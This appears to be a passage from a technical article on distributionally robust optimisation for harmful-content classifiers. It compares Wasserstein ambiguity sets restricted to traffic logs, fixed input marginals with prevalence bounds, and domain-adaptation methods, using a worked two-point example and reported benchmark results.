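| 0.2 | Plain ball | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | Restricted to the log | 2.35 | 0.91 | 0.306 |
| 0.5 | Plain ball | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
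| 0.5 | Restricted to the log | 1.24 | 0.78 | 0.547 |

The main attraction of restricted training is that it can use a larger radius. At a radius of 0.5, plain robust training produces a classifier that ignores its input, while restricted training still produces a usable one and doesn't collapse until the radius reaches 1.

The lower bound does not cover shifts to inputs missing from the logs, though. The original classifier has a loss of 4.02 on a harmful prompt at −1. Moving the harmful training prompt there would add 1.30 to the loss per unit of distance, more than any move in the first table, but the maximum excludes this move because no logged input is at −1. If 5% of traffic changes from harmful prompts at 2 to harmful prompts at −1, traffic moves by 0.15, which is within the radius, yet the expected loss is 0.321, above the bound of 0.311.

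Retraining makes this worse. The retrained classifier has a slope of 2.35, so its loss on a harmful prompt at −1 is 4.71, against 2.83 for the classifier trained on the plain ball. It is more confident because the restricted method assumes that such prompts won't arrive.

Support restriction removes unrealistic inputs, but the maximiser can still assign unrealistic labels to realistic ones. The input at 0.2 is close to the known benign prompt and may well be harmless, yet the figure of 0.311 comes entirely from assuming that it is harmful.

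### Smoothing the maximum and training

With 10,000 labelled examples and 100,000 logged inputs, the linear program would have 2.1 billion variables. The dual avoids most of that, but each training step still needs the largest value over 210,000 candidates, which Blanchet and Kang considered too expensive. They replace the maximum with a smooth approximation known as log-sum-exp:

$$\phi_\tau(z_i)=\lambda\varepsilon+\tau\ln\sum_{u\in\mathcal C}\exp\!\Big(\frac{\ell(u)-\lambda c(u,z_i)}{\tau}\Big).$$

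The largest term dominates the sum when $\tau$ is small. If $\phi$ is the same expression with the exact maximum, then

$$\phi\ \le\ \phi_\tau\ \le\ \phi+\tau\ln|\mathcal C|.$$

The smoothed objective is therefore never too low, and it is too high by at most $\tau\ln|\mathcal C|$. For 210,000 candidates, the logarithm is about 12.3, so a $\tau$ of 0.0008 keeps the error below 0.01. The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates, since doubling that number adds only 0.7 to the logarithm.

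The gradient of $\phi_\tau$ is a weighted average of the gradients at the candidates, with the exponentials as weights. One can write it as a ratio of two averages over $\mathcal C$ and estimate both from a random batch. A ratio of two small-sample averages is biased, however, even when each average is unbiased. Blanchet and Kang remove the bias with a randomisation trick from simulation. Each step of their stochastic gradient algorithm goes like this:

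1. Draw a labelled example at random.
2. Draw a whole number $G\ge0$ from a geometric distribution with success probability $1-2^{-3/2}$, about 0.65. Small values are common and large ones rare.
3. Draw $2^{G+1}$ candidates uniformly from $\mathcal C$, and one more on its own.
4. Compute the ratio from the whole batch and from each half of it. Subtract the average of the two half-batch ratios from the whole-batch ratio, and divide the difference by the probability of the value of $G$ that came up.
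5. Add the ratio from the single extra candidate. This gives the gradient estimate for the classifier's parameters, and a similar calculation gives the one for $\lambda$.
6. Move both a small step downhill, and set $\lambda$ to zero if it has gone negative.

Step 4 works because each difference measures how much the bias changes when the batch doubles. Dividing by the probability of $G$ makes up for how rarely large batches occur, so on average the differences add up to exactly the correction for the single-candidate estimate. A step uses between five and six candidates on average, whatever the size of the log.

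The estimates are unbiased but likely to be very noisy. When $\tau$ is small enough for a tight bound, a few candidates carry nearly all the weight, and five or six uniform draws from 210,000 will almost always miss them. For a linear classifier on stored embeddings, an engineer today would probably skip the trick and compute the exact maximum. Scoring 100,000 logged vectors of 1,000 coordinates takes about 100 million multiplications, which is little work for a graphics processor. The exact maximum is harder to compute when fine-tuning a whole language model, because every update changes the embeddings of the entire log.

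If the loss is convex in the classifier's parameters, as it is for logistic regression, the whole objective is convex in the parameters and $\lambda$ together, so gradient descent with suitable step sizes approaches the best solution. This is not guaranteed for deep networks, because their loss is generally not convex in the parameters.

### Results on five datasets

Blanchet and Kang announce six binary classification datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection, and report results for five. They split each dataset at random into labelled, unlabelled and test parts, and repeated this 200 times. They compared their method with logistic regression under a lasso penalty and with two semi-supervised methods. One of these, entropy regularisation, rewards confident predictions on unlabelled inputs. The other, self-training, labels those inputs with the classifier's own predictions and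 trains again. Average test accuracies were:

| Dataset | Labelled | Unlabelled | Test | Penalised logistic regression | Better of the two semi-supervised methods | Restricted robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 40 | 200 | 329 | .929 | .955 | .956 |
| qsar | 80 | 500 | 475 | .646 | .731 | .734 |
| Magic | 30 | 9,000 | 9,990 | .665 | .721 | .733 |
| Minibone | 30 | 5,000 | 125,034 | .717 | .708 | .710 |
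| Spambase | 150 | 1,500 | 2,951 | .811 | .883 | .892 |

The comparison with penalised logistic regression is the most informative because that method amounts to robust training on a plain Wasserstein ball. The restriction improved accuracy on four of the five datasets and lowered it by 0.7 percentage points on the fifth, Minibone. The gain was 8 points on Spambase, a junk email dataset and the closest of the five to moderation. The advantage over the better semi-supervised method is much smaller, between 0.1 and 1.2 points, and is hard to distinguish from noise on Breast Cancer, qsar and Minibone.

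The restricted method did better on test loss, with the lowest value on all five datasets. On Minibone it averaged 0.609, against 0.910 for penalised logistic regression and 1.98 for entropy regularisation. Scoring every item 0.5 would give a loss of 0.693, so those two methods were confidently wrong often enough to do worse than a constant score. This matters more if operators read scores as probabilities than if they only use them to rank items and choose a threshold.

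The experiments support the claim that unlabelled inputs help when labels are few, but they don't test robustness to changes in traffic after training. Random splitting gives the labelled, unlabelled and test sets the same distribution, and Blanchet and Kang chose the radius by cross-validation, which under those conditions measures sampling error. The labelled sets are tiny by moderation standards, and the gain from unlabelled inputs would presumably shrink with more labels.

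### How fast the radius should shrink

Blanchet and Kang also analyse how to set the radius using robust Wasserstein profile inference, which requires only that the ambiguity set contain at least one distribution for which the true best classifier is optimal. Restricting the support removes some of these distributions, so the required radius is at least as large as it would be without the restriction.

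They derive the rate for linear regression, with the squared Euclidean distance as transport cost and an unlabelled sample that grows in proportion to $n$. In one or two dimensions the radius shrinks as $1/n$. In $d\ge3$ dimensions it shrinks as

$$n^{-\left(\frac12+\frac{3}{2d+2}\right)}.$$

Without the restriction, it would shrink as $1/n$ in any dimension. This is consistent with the $1/\sqrt N$ of the previous section, because *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2016) gives a rate of $n^{-\rho/2}$ when the cost is distance to the power $\rho$. The rate is therefore $1/n$ for $\rho = 2$ and $1/\sqrt n$ for $\rho = 1$.

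A rough calculation reproduces the exponent. Sampling error shifts the average of $n$ examples by about $1/\sqrt n$, so the maximiser needs enough budget to undo a shift of that size. On the plain ball it moves every example by $1/\sqrt n$, at a squared cost of $1/n$. On a finite set, most examples have no candidate that close. The share of examples with a candidate within distance $r$ is about $nr^d$. If those examples move by $r$ and the others stay, the average movement is $nr^{d+1}$, which reaches $1/\sqrt n$ when $r=n^{-3/(2d+2)}$. Multiplying the average movement by $r$ gives the squared cost, which matches the formula above.

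So a hundredfold increase in data shrinks the radius 100-fold in two dimensions, 56-fold in three and about 12-fold in 30. Blanchet and Kang expect the relevant $d$ to be the dimension of the surface the inputs lie on, rather than the number of coordinates. Much of the slowdown in higher dimensions also comes from squaring the distance in the cost. With plain distance, one long move has the same cost as many short ones of the same total length, and the same rough calculation gives $1/\sqrt n$ in every dimension.

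Either way, the proof assumes that the labelled and unlabelled inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution, so this radius, like the unrestricted one, allows for sampling error but not for drift.

### Whether the log covers future inputs

The restriction is harmless if future inputs resemble logged ones. Suppose first that traffic doesn't change at all, and that the log is a random sample of $L$ inputs. A type of input that makes up a share $p$ of traffic appears in the log with probability $1-(1-p)^L$, or roughly $1-e^{-pL}$:

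| Frequency of the type | Chance that a log of 100,000 contains it | Log size for a 95% chance | Arrivals per day in 10 million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 300,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10% | 3 million | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 30 million | 1 |

An input type that reaches the system ten times a day thus has a 90% chance of being absent from a log of 100,000. This matters in moderation, though it might not for a spam filter, because harmful items are themselves rare. At the 0.04% prevalence that Markov and colleagues found for self-harm, a log of that size holds about 40 such prompts, which must represent every language and phrasing people use to raise the subject.

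*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes the same problem in safety testing. Test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models receive billions a day, so a failure that never occurs in testing can still occur in use. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to produce a harmful output, fit a line to the ten highest scores on a suitable scale, and extrapolate to the expected maximum for a larger number of queries. With 900 queries they forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. A similar method might help estimate how bad the unlogged tail is, though it would need labels. It also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues note that even beta-test data would not account for changes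 over time.

Evidence from live chatbot traffic suggests that most prompts are not close to any sent before. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 comparisons from May to December 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people send a prompt to two models and vote on the answers. It treats two prompts as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is at least 0.7. About 75% of each day's prompts had no duplicate from any earlier day. The share fell at first as the record grew, then levelled off at 70–80%, so a longer log would still have left many prompts without a match. The duplicates were mostly greetings, stock test questions such as how many r's are in "strawberry", and prompts that one user sent several times.

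People who visit Chatbot Arena to test models probably send more unusual prompts than ordinary users do. Also, not every new prompt matters to the classifier. In the two-point example, a harmful prompt at 0.25 is missing from the log, but leaving it out does no harm because its loss of 1.70 is slightly below the 1.78 of the logged candidate at 0.2. Leaving out the prompt at −1 does harm because its loss is far higher than that of anything nearby in the log. The method needs each future input to have a logged neighbour on which the classifier does about as badly. Arena's figures don't show whether logs contain such neighbours, so an engineer would have to check with labelled samples of recent traffic.

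One partial remedy is to expand the candidate set with inputs that no user has sent. Blanchet and Kang (2016), in *Sample Out-Of-Sample Inference Based on Wasserstein Distance*, use the same finite construction for an insurance company that has a sample of past losses and a list of stress scenarios from its regulator, which need not come from the same distribution. They then find the worst-case distribution over both the losses and the scenarios, within a fixed distance of the company's sample. A moderation team could likewise protect against cases it has thought of by adding prompts from its testers, or translations of known harmful prompts into languages that the log barely covers.

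### Finite support and small balls

Strictly speaking, if inputs are continuous, the restricted set never contains the true distribution. A continuous distribution gives any finite set of candidate inputs a probability of zero, whereas every distribution in the restricted set gives the candidates a total probability of one. The guarantee requires containment, so it fails however large the log is. Text is discrete, but the number of possible prompts is so large that the conclusion hardly changes, because a single future prompt missing from the log breaks containment.

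Chen and Paschalidis object that restricting the support gives up a strength of Wasserstein sets, which *FDR-SVM* (2024) describes as the ability to contain both discrete and continuous distributions, whatever the training data look like. They add that with no unlabelled data, the method protects only against reweightings of the labelled examples, which is the weakness of the Kullback–Leibler ball. With a traffic log, the method allows new inputs, but only those in the log.

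A simple fix is to let the maximiser use any point in a small ball around each candidate. If every future input lies within distance $r$ of a candidate with the same label, balls of radius $r$ ensure that the ambiguity set contains the true distribution whenever it is within the Wasserstein radius. In the two-point example, balls of radius 0.1 raise the worst case only from 0.311 to 0.319, and balls of radius 0.5 raise it to 0.348. Balls must have radius 1.2 to reach the harmful prompt at −1, which raises the worst case to 0.386, still well below the 0.527 for the unrestricted Wasserstein ball.

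Engineers who prefer to keep the finite set can widen the bound instead. Moving each future input to its nearest candidate changes the distance from the training data by at most $r$ and, for a logistic classifier, changes the loss by at most $r\lVert w\rVert_*$. The true expected loss is therefore at most the restricted worst case at radius $\varepsilon+r$, plus $r\lVert w\rVert_*$.

It is doubtful that $r$ can be small for text. For embeddings of length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to a distance of 0.77, and two vectors at right angles are 1.41 apart. Most of Arena's prompts had no earlier prompt within 0.77. Balls big enough to reach them would extend more than half the distance between two unrelated texts, and the set would again include many points that correspond to no text.

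A ball around a prompt in embedding space also contains prompts that are not paraphrases of it. Cheema, Aamir and colleagues (2025), in *TweakLLM*, studied systems that save computation by reusing an old answer when a new question has a similar embedding. At a similarity threshold of 0.7, about 10% of the matches among pairs of Quora questions were wrong by human judgement. Raising the threshold to 0.97 cut the errors to 3%, but the system then found only about a fifth of the true duplicates. A small change in wording can change what a user wants, so a ball around a harmless prompt may contain a harmful one. The ambiguity set allows for this at logged inputs, which it includes with both labels, but not at labelled examples, which it includes only with their own labels.

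Sinkhorn distributionally robust optimisation is a smoother alternative that adds an entropy term to the transport distance, which spreads probability out instead of concentrating it. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) reports that the worst case on the plain ball needs at most $n+1$ points, and raises the concern that training then guards against the wrong family of distributions. The restricted example fits this pattern, with two training prompts and a worst case on three points. In the Sinkhorn version, the worst case has the same support as a reference distribution that the designer chooses. *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) argues that discrete worst cases can also be too conservative when the true distribution is known to be continuous. For moderation, the reference could be the traffic log with a little random noise added to each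 input. The worst case would then have some density near every logged input, and the noise level would play the role of the ball's radius.

In *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data*, Najafi, Maeda and colleagues (2019) include the unlabelled inputs in the starting distribution itself. As Chen and Paschalidis explain, each unlabelled input receives a probability for each label, and the Wasserstein ball is centred on the combined data. Training picks the label probabilities that keep the worst-case loss low, which Najafi and colleagues call an optimistic learner, while a pessimistic version guards against the worst labels. With deep networks, their method performed about as well as the leading alternatives on several benchmark datasets. Because it does not limit the support, the maximiser can move both logged and labelled inputs to points never seen in traffic,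 including distant ones. A transport cost that grows faster than distance, such as its square, can keep the moves short.

Small balls and added noise address inputs that are missing from the log, but odd inputs that are in the log also cause trouble. The restriction allows any input that has occurred and does not limit how much probability the maximiser can give it. Suppose a user once pasted a corrupted file, and the log contains a single input at −50. Its harmful copy has a loss of 102, and the worst case for the original classifier rises from 0.311 to 0.519, almost the value for the plain ball. The maximiser reaches this value by giving that one input 0.4% of all traffic, which in a log of 100,000 is nearly 400 times its actual share. Larger logs are more likely to include such inputs, so collecting more traffic improves coverage but also brings back the pessimism that the restriction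 was meant to remove. Deleting outliers by hand would help, but it risks deleting the rare harmful prompts that the classifier most needs to handle. Support restriction also ignores how often each kind of input occurs, which can be measured from the log.

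## Constraining the whole input distribution and the share of harmful items

Frogner and colleagues use this frequency information. Their method restricts the maximiser to inputs from the log and requires each kind of input to keep its share of traffic. If 2% of logged requests are for help with spreadsheets, such requests make up 2% of every distribution in the ambiguity set. The maximiser can still choose, within limits, which of them count as harmful.

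This largely solves the problem of the corrupted file at −50. The file keeps its share of one in the log's 100,000 inputs, so even with the harmful label and a loss of 102, it adds only about 0.001 to the average loss. Under support restriction, it raised the worst case by 0.21.

### Fixing the input marginal and bounding prevalence

Let $P_X$ be the input marginal of production traffic, and suppose the designer believes that prevalence lies between $\underline p$ and $\overline p$. The ambiguity set is the part of the Wasserstein ball that agrees with both:

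$$\mathcal P=\Big\{Q:\ W(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon,\quad Q_X=P_X,\quad \underline p\le Q(y=1)\le\overline p\Big\}.$$

Every distribution in this set has the same input marginal, so they differ only in their label rules, $P(y\mid x)$. The radius limits how far those rules can depart from the training labels. To label a logged input harmful, the maximiser must either move probability there from a harmful training example, which uses more of the radius the further away that example is, or move it from a benign example and incur the penalty $\kappa$ for changing the label.

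Frogner and colleagues assume that the labelled and unlabelled samples come from the same distribution, but the definition of the set doesn't require this. An engineer can combine last year's labels with last week's log, as long as the radius covers the difference between them.

### The two-point example with traffic shares

Suppose the classifier still has logit $2(x-1)$, the training prompts are still a benign one at 0 and a harmful one at 2, and label changes are still forbidden, but half of traffic is at 0.2 and half at 1.6. Matching this marginal with the least transport means moving the benign half from 0 to 0.2 and the harmful half from 2 to 1.6, an average distance of $0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.4=0.3$. If the radius is below 0.3, no distribution in the ball has this marginal, so the ambiguity set is empty.

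At a radius of exactly 0.3, the set contains one distribution, on which the classifier's average loss is 0.224. With a larger radius, the maximiser can move some benign probability to 1.6 and the same amount of harmful probability to 0.2. Moving 1% of the total probability in each direction adds 0.028 to both the transport cost and the average loss, so the worst-case loss rises by the same amount as the radius, reaching 0.324 at a radius of 0.4.

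The table compares this with the two earlier ambiguity sets, first for the original classifier and then after retraining with the midpoint fixed at 1:

| Ambiguity set | Original classifier's worst case, radius 0.4 | Best slope, radius 0.5 | Retrained worst case, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ball | 0.927 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Restricted to the log | 0.495 | 1.24 | 0.547 |
| Matching the log's input marginal | 0.324 | 2.54 | 0.414 |

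Even with the marginal fixed, the best classifier still scores every input 0.5 once the radius reaches 1, just as it does with support restriction. At that radius, the budget is large enough to make each logged input harmful half of the time.

### The dual and its multipliers

As with the plain ball, one can remove each constraint and charge a price in its place. Writing $\ell(x,y)$ for the classifier's loss on input $x$ with label $y$, the worst case equals

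$$\min_{\lambda,\,\overline\mu,\,\underline\mu\ge0,\ \beta}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\beta_i+\overline\mu\,\overline p-\underline\mu\,\underline p+\mathbb E_{x\sim P_X}\Big[\max_{i,\,y}\ \ell(x,y)-\lambda c\big((x,y),z_i\big)-\beta_i-(\overline\mu-\underline\mu)\,y\Big]\Big\}.$$

For the plain ball, the inner maximum ran over possible destinations for each labelled example. Here it runs over possible sources for each logged input: the maximiser picks the labelled example $i$ that supplies the input's probability, and the label $y$ that the input receives. The multipliers have the following roles:

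- $\lambda$ is the price of transport, as before.
- $\beta_i$ is the price of using labelled example $i$. Each example has only $1/n$ of probability to supply, and without this price many logged inputs might draw on the same few examples. It can be negative, which makes an underused example cheaper.
- $\overline\mu$ is a charge on every harmful label, and is positive only if the maximiser would otherwise exceed the upper bound on prevalence.
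- $\underline\mu$ is a subsidy for harmful labels, for cases where prevalence would otherwise fall below the lower bound.

In the two-point example at radius 0.4, the best multipliers are $\lambda=1$ and $\beta_i=0$ for both prompts. The inner maximum is then −0.016 for the input at 0.2 and −0.137 for the input at 1.6. Their average is −0.076, and adding $\lambda\varepsilon=0.4$ gives 0.324 again.

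Frogner and colleagues prove that the dual is exact if the ambiguity set is not empty, the input space is closed and bounded, and the transport cost is finite. Embeddings of length 1 meet the condition on the input space. Because the cost must be finite, the designer cannot forbid label changes outright, but can make the penalty $\kappa$ for them as large as desired. Frogner and colleagues regard the finite-cost condition as an artefact of the proof.

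### What an empty set tells the designer

If the radius is too small to reach the observed traffic, the constrained set is empty and the dual has no minimum. The plain ball gives an answer at any radius, so a designer using it cannot tell from the calculation that the radius is too small. In the two-point example at radius 0.2, the bound is $0.224-0.1\lambda$ for large enough $\lambda$, which decreases without limit. Log loss cannot be negative, so a negative bound proves that the set is empty. In their experiments, Frogner and colleagues found the smallest workable radius by a binary search for the point where the objective stops being negative.

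The radius needed for containment is at least that threshold, which the designer can compute without labelling any traffic. If the designer sets no bounds on prevalence, the threshold equals the Wasserstein distance between the labelled inputs and the logged inputs. Some of this distance is sampling error.

Bounds on prevalence can raise the threshold radius. Suppose the two-point system must satisfy the constraint that only 10% of traffic is harmful. Half of the training probability is on harmful items, so if label changes are forbidden, the set is empty at every radius. If each label change has a transport cost of 0.5, meeting the bound requires relabelling 40% of the probability, which raises the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5. In the OpenAI data of Markov and colleagues, the harmful share is 40% in the selected samples and 3.4% in random traffic. That gap alone would require a radius of at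 least $0.366\kappa$, which is another reason to reweight the training data first.

An empty set can therefore mean that the inputs have moved further than the designer allowed for, or that the bounds on prevalence are inconsistent with the labelled data. A non-empty set is much weaker evidence that the assumptions hold. If users had swapped the meanings of the two prompts, so that the one at 0.2 was now harmful and the one at 1.6 benign, the log would be the same and the threshold would still be 0.3, but the true distribution would be at a distance of 1.7.

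A radius just above the threshold is also risky. At the threshold, the method is ordinary training on the log, with labels assigned by the minimum-cost transport plan. In the two-point example, a classifier can separate the classes perfectly under those labels, so training would make the slope steeper without limit.

### Training and its cost

Frogner and colleagues train with stochastic gradient descent. Each step draws a small batch of inputs from the log and finds the labelled example and label that maximise the term in square brackets for each input. The algorithm then updates the classifier's parameters to reduce the loss on those labels. It raises $\lambda$ if the average transport cost in the batch exceeds $\varepsilon$ and lowers it otherwise. It also raises $\beta_i$ for any example chosen for more than $1/n$ of the batch, and adjusts $\overline\mu$ and $\underline\mu$ according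 to the share of harmful labels.

Each step searches every labelled example, so its computing time grows linearly with the number of labelled examples. The time doesn't depend on the size of the log, whereas the exact maximum in Blanchet and Kang's method runs over the whole log. Frogner and colleagues warn that the computing time might rule out large labelled datasets. On one of their datasets, a step took 0.022 seconds on a server processor, or about 37 minutes for 100,000 steps.

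This computation looks manageable for moderation with frozen embeddings. With 10,000 labelled examples, batches of 100 and embeddings of 1,000 coordinates, each step needs about a billion multiplications, which a graphics processor can do quickly. Fine-tuning the language model would be harder, as it was for support restriction.

### The guarantee and its conditions

If the true distribution lies in the ambiguity set, the expression inside the dual's outer braces is an upper bound on the true expected loss. This holds for any classifier and any permitted values of the multipliers, so stopping training early loosens the bound but does not invalidate it.

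The engineer has to estimate the average over $P_X$ from a sample. Frogner and colleagues show that the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of unlabelled inputs, which are easy to collect. With 100,000 inputs, the estimate is too low by at most about $0.004R$ at 95% confidence, where $R$ is the width of the range over which the inner maximum varies. Their formula assumes that the classifier and multipliers are fixed, so the engineer should hold back part of the log from training and use it for this estimate.

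The ambiguity set now contains the true distribution only if that distribution lies within the radius, its prevalence lies within the bounds, and its input marginal is exactly $P_X$. The last condition is the hardest to meet for a deployed classifier, because traffic keeps changing after the engineer collects the log. Suppose that in the two-point example 3% of traffic shifts from harmful prompts at 1.6 to harmful prompts at −1. The new distribution is 0.378 from the training data, within the radius of 0.4, but the original classifier's expected loss is 0.336, above the bound of 0.324.

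Support restriction also fails on new inputs like this one, but it allows the mix of logged inputs to change, which a fixed marginal does not. A fixed marginal is therefore better suited to an existing gap between old labels and current traffic than to future changes.

Frogner and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes noise-free unlabelled data. They suggest requiring only that the input marginal lie in a second Wasserstein ball around the log, which would also leave some room for drift. The worst case would still be a linear program, but their training method needs a dual with finitely many parameters, and they do not know whether this program has one.

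### Strong and weak knowledge of prevalence

The bounds on prevalence can come from outside knowledge, from another dataset or from the labelled examples. Frogner and colleagues test a strong prior, which gives the exact label shares, and a weak prior, which gives only a 95% confidence interval calculated from the labelled sample.

The two-point example shows the effect of bounding prevalence if label changes are allowed, each counting as a distance of 0.5, and the radius stays at 0.4. With no bounds, the maximiser uses the rest of the radius to relabel benign prompts at 0.2 as harmful, which raises prevalence to 70% and gives a worst case of 0.544. The worst case falls to 0.514 if prevalence must stay between 45% and 55%, and to 0.504 if it must be exactly 50%. The differences are small because relabelling in either direction raises the loss by a similar amount. An upper bound matters more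 when harm is rare, because without one the maximiser can relabel a great deal of ordinary traffic as harmful.

Many moderation teams would be mistaken to derive a weak prior from their training labels. Suppose a team labels 1,000 items that it selected because they looked suspicious, and 40% turn out to be undesired. The 95% interval is then about 37% to 43%. If prevalence in real traffic is 3.4%, the true distribution lies outside the ambiguity set, however large the radius. The team should instead label a random sample of traffic, where 34 undesired items in 1,000 would give an interval of about 2.4% to 4.7%.

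### Comparison on fourteen datasets

Frogner and colleagues also tested this method in the UCI experiments where the plain ball collapsed, using the same radius, the smallest at which the ball contained the full dataset. They used 14 datasets with up to 617 features and repeated each draw of labelled examples 40 times. They call a guarantee vacuous if the worst-case loss is at least $\ln 2$, the loss from predicting by coin toss.

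The new method gave a non-vacuous guarantee on all 14 datasets with the strong prior and on 11 with the weak prior, compared with only one for the plain ball. Even ordinary logistic regression predicts poorly on the three datasets that had no such guarantee under the weak prior.

Part of the strong prior's success can be achieved just by knowing the share of positive examples. In one dataset, that share is 11.2%. A classifier that scores every item 0.112 has a loss of 0.35 on every distribution in the ambiguity set, well below the $\ln 2$ of a coin toss, so its guarantee is non-vacuous even though it ignores the inputs. This can't explain the results on the datasets with equal classes. The constraint on inputs must have helped there, because no constant score guarantees a loss below $\ln 2$ on those datasets.

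These results concern guarantees, and Frogner and colleagues stress that they do not measure accuracy on new data. They also do not test a shift, because the labelled and unlabelled examples came from the same dataset. The researchers needed every label in the full dataset to calculate the radius. A content-moderation engineer could calculate the radius below which the ambiguity set is empty, but not the distance to the true distribution. Harmful items are also much rarer in production traffic than the smaller class was in these datasets, where it made up at least 7% of examples.

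### Taking the largest radius that leaves the classifier confident

Engineers usually choose the radius of a plain ball by cross-validation, which favours a radius too small for containment. With the new method, by contrast, Frogner and colleagues could raise the radius above the threshold to gain robustness while test performance stayed roughly level, until the classifier's confidence dropped sharply. They used 100 labelled examples in this experiment.

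They therefore propose taking the largest radius at which the classifier remains confident, where confidence is the probability it gives to its preferred label. In their experiments, requiring a median confidence of 0.7 on the unlabelled inputs often gave a radius large enough to cover the true distribution. In the two-point example, confidence on both logged inputs stays above 0.7 up to a radius of about 0.67, more than twice the threshold radius.

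The rule has no theoretical guarantee, since a classifier can be confident at a radius that is still too small. It also stops working when harm is rare. If the designer states that prevalence is 0.04%, a classifier that scores every prompt 0.0004 has a confidence of 0.9996 and would pass the test at any radius, despite being useless. A moderation team would need a different stopping rule, such as one based on recall at a fixed false positive rate on a small set of recent labelled traffic.

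### Designs for a labelled and an unlabelled source that differ

Other researchers assume that the labelled and unlabelled data have different distributions, so they also need an assumption about how labels carry over. The simplest is covariate shift, which *Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes as a change in the inputs alone. Even if this assumption holds, there may be few labelled examples near the new inputs, so the relationship between inputs and labels there remains uncertain.

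In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) centre the ambiguity set on the new inputs instead of the labelled examples. They train a model on all the labelled data and keep its internal features. They then draw ten random subsamples of the labelled data, each a fifth of its size, and fit a logistic regression to each, which gives ten slightly different label rules. If the data come from several real sources, such as different products, each source can supply its own rule.

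The maximiser can move each new input by up to a fixed distance in feature space, as in per-example adversarial training, and can choose how much weight to give each label rule. Training alternates between moving the inputs, shifting weight towards the rules on which the classifier does worst, and updating the classifier.

Three of their six tests were on recognising digits from a new source, and the other three used images with a misleading cue. In Waterbirds, for instance, the background of a photograph usually matches the type of bird. In these three tests, the labelled data contained the three largest groups of images, and the classifier had to work on the remaining group. The table gives accuracy on that group in per cent. The last column is for GroupDRO, a method that trains for the worst of several named groups, when it also has labels for the target group:

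| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Kim and colleagues | Kim and colleagues, tuned without target labels | GroupDRO with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 48.4 | 87.3 | 83.3 | 90.6 |
| CelebA | 35.5 | 85.0 | 76.0 | 89.3 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.9 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 73.1 |

The first two gains are large, especially since Waterbirds had only 56 unlabelled target images. The main results relied on ten labelled target images per class to tune the two limits on the maximiser, but most of the gain remained without those labelled images.

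The method assumes that the true label rule for new inputs is a mixture of the rules learned from old data. This assumption may fail on Colored MNIST. A classifier trained the ordinary way was wrong on 99% of the target images, which suggests that it had learned to use colour instead of shape. If all ten rules also relied on colour, no mixture of them would be right. Similarly, in moderation, if users adopt a new code word for a drug and no labelled example contains it, every rule may score it as harmless, and then every mixture will too. Kim and colleagues tested only images and leave text to future work.

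A different approach uses the classifier's own predictions as labels for the unlabelled data. *Out-of-Domain Unlabeled Data Improves Generalization* (Saberi, Movasaghinia and colleagues, 2023) adds a penalty to robust training on the labelled examples. For each unlabelled input, the method considers every way of moving the input and takes the largest value of the loss minus a multiplier times the distance moved. The same quantity appears in the dual for the plain Wasserstein ball, but here the multiplier is fixed. The penalty is high if a short move would change the prediction, so training pushes the decision boundary away from regions where unlabelled inputs are dense.

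The method requires no assumption about the true labels of the shifted data, but it does assume that each class forms a cluster in the labelled domain, and the theory covers two Gaussian clusters. In a simulation with 200 features, a classifier trained on 10 labelled examples had an accuracy of 0.59. Adding 10,000 unlabelled points raised this to 0.81 when the points came from a shifted distribution and 0.82 when they were unshifted. Training on 10,000 labelled examples gave 0.83. On images of tissue samples, adding 3,000 unlabelled images from another dataset to 50 labelled ones raised accuracy from 0.82 to 0.87.

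However, these figures measure accuracy on the distribution that supplied the labels, whereas a moderation team usually wants good performance on the new traffic. The method would suit a team that has a few labels for a small product and wants to use unlabelled traffic from a larger one. The cluster assumption is also doubtful for harmful content, since much of what moderators argue about is borderline. If the classifier already mislabels some kind of harmful input as harmless, the penalty will make it more confident in that error.

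Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) have the same aim in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*. Their proof requires that neither class's average moves by more than some fraction, at most a quarter, of the distance between the two new averages. The traffic in the two-point example would fail this test, because the harmful average moves by 0.4 and the new averages are 1.4 apart, a ratio of 0.29.

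In *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024) use a second dataset to shrink the ambiguity set. They draw one Wasserstein ball around the training data and another around the second dataset, and guard only against distributions that lie in both balls. *Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift* also intersects two balls, but centres them on two estimates that are built from the same training data and tend to fail in different places.

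The intersection is non-empty only if the two radii add up to at least the distance between the centres. In the two-point example, labelling the log with 0.2 as benign and 1.6 as harmful would put the centres 0.3 apart. With a second radius of zero, the first would have to be at least 0.3, the same threshold as before. A positive second radius lets the input marginal vary, which is the flexibility Frogner and colleagues wanted to add.

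Selvi and colleagues prove that finding the worst case for log loss over two balls is NP-hard, even with one example in each dataset. They instead solve a conservative approximation, which can ignore the second dataset if it doesn't help. Their method also protects against a small change to each input at test time. With such changes, it had the lowest error on all ten UCI datasets tested, though on Spambase the error was 9.81%, compared with 9.83% for a single ball. In a test on telling handwritten ones from sevens, with 1,000 training images, 1,000 images by other writers and no changes at test time, the error was 1.55% for ordinary logistic regression, 0.64% for a single ball and 0.53% for two balls.

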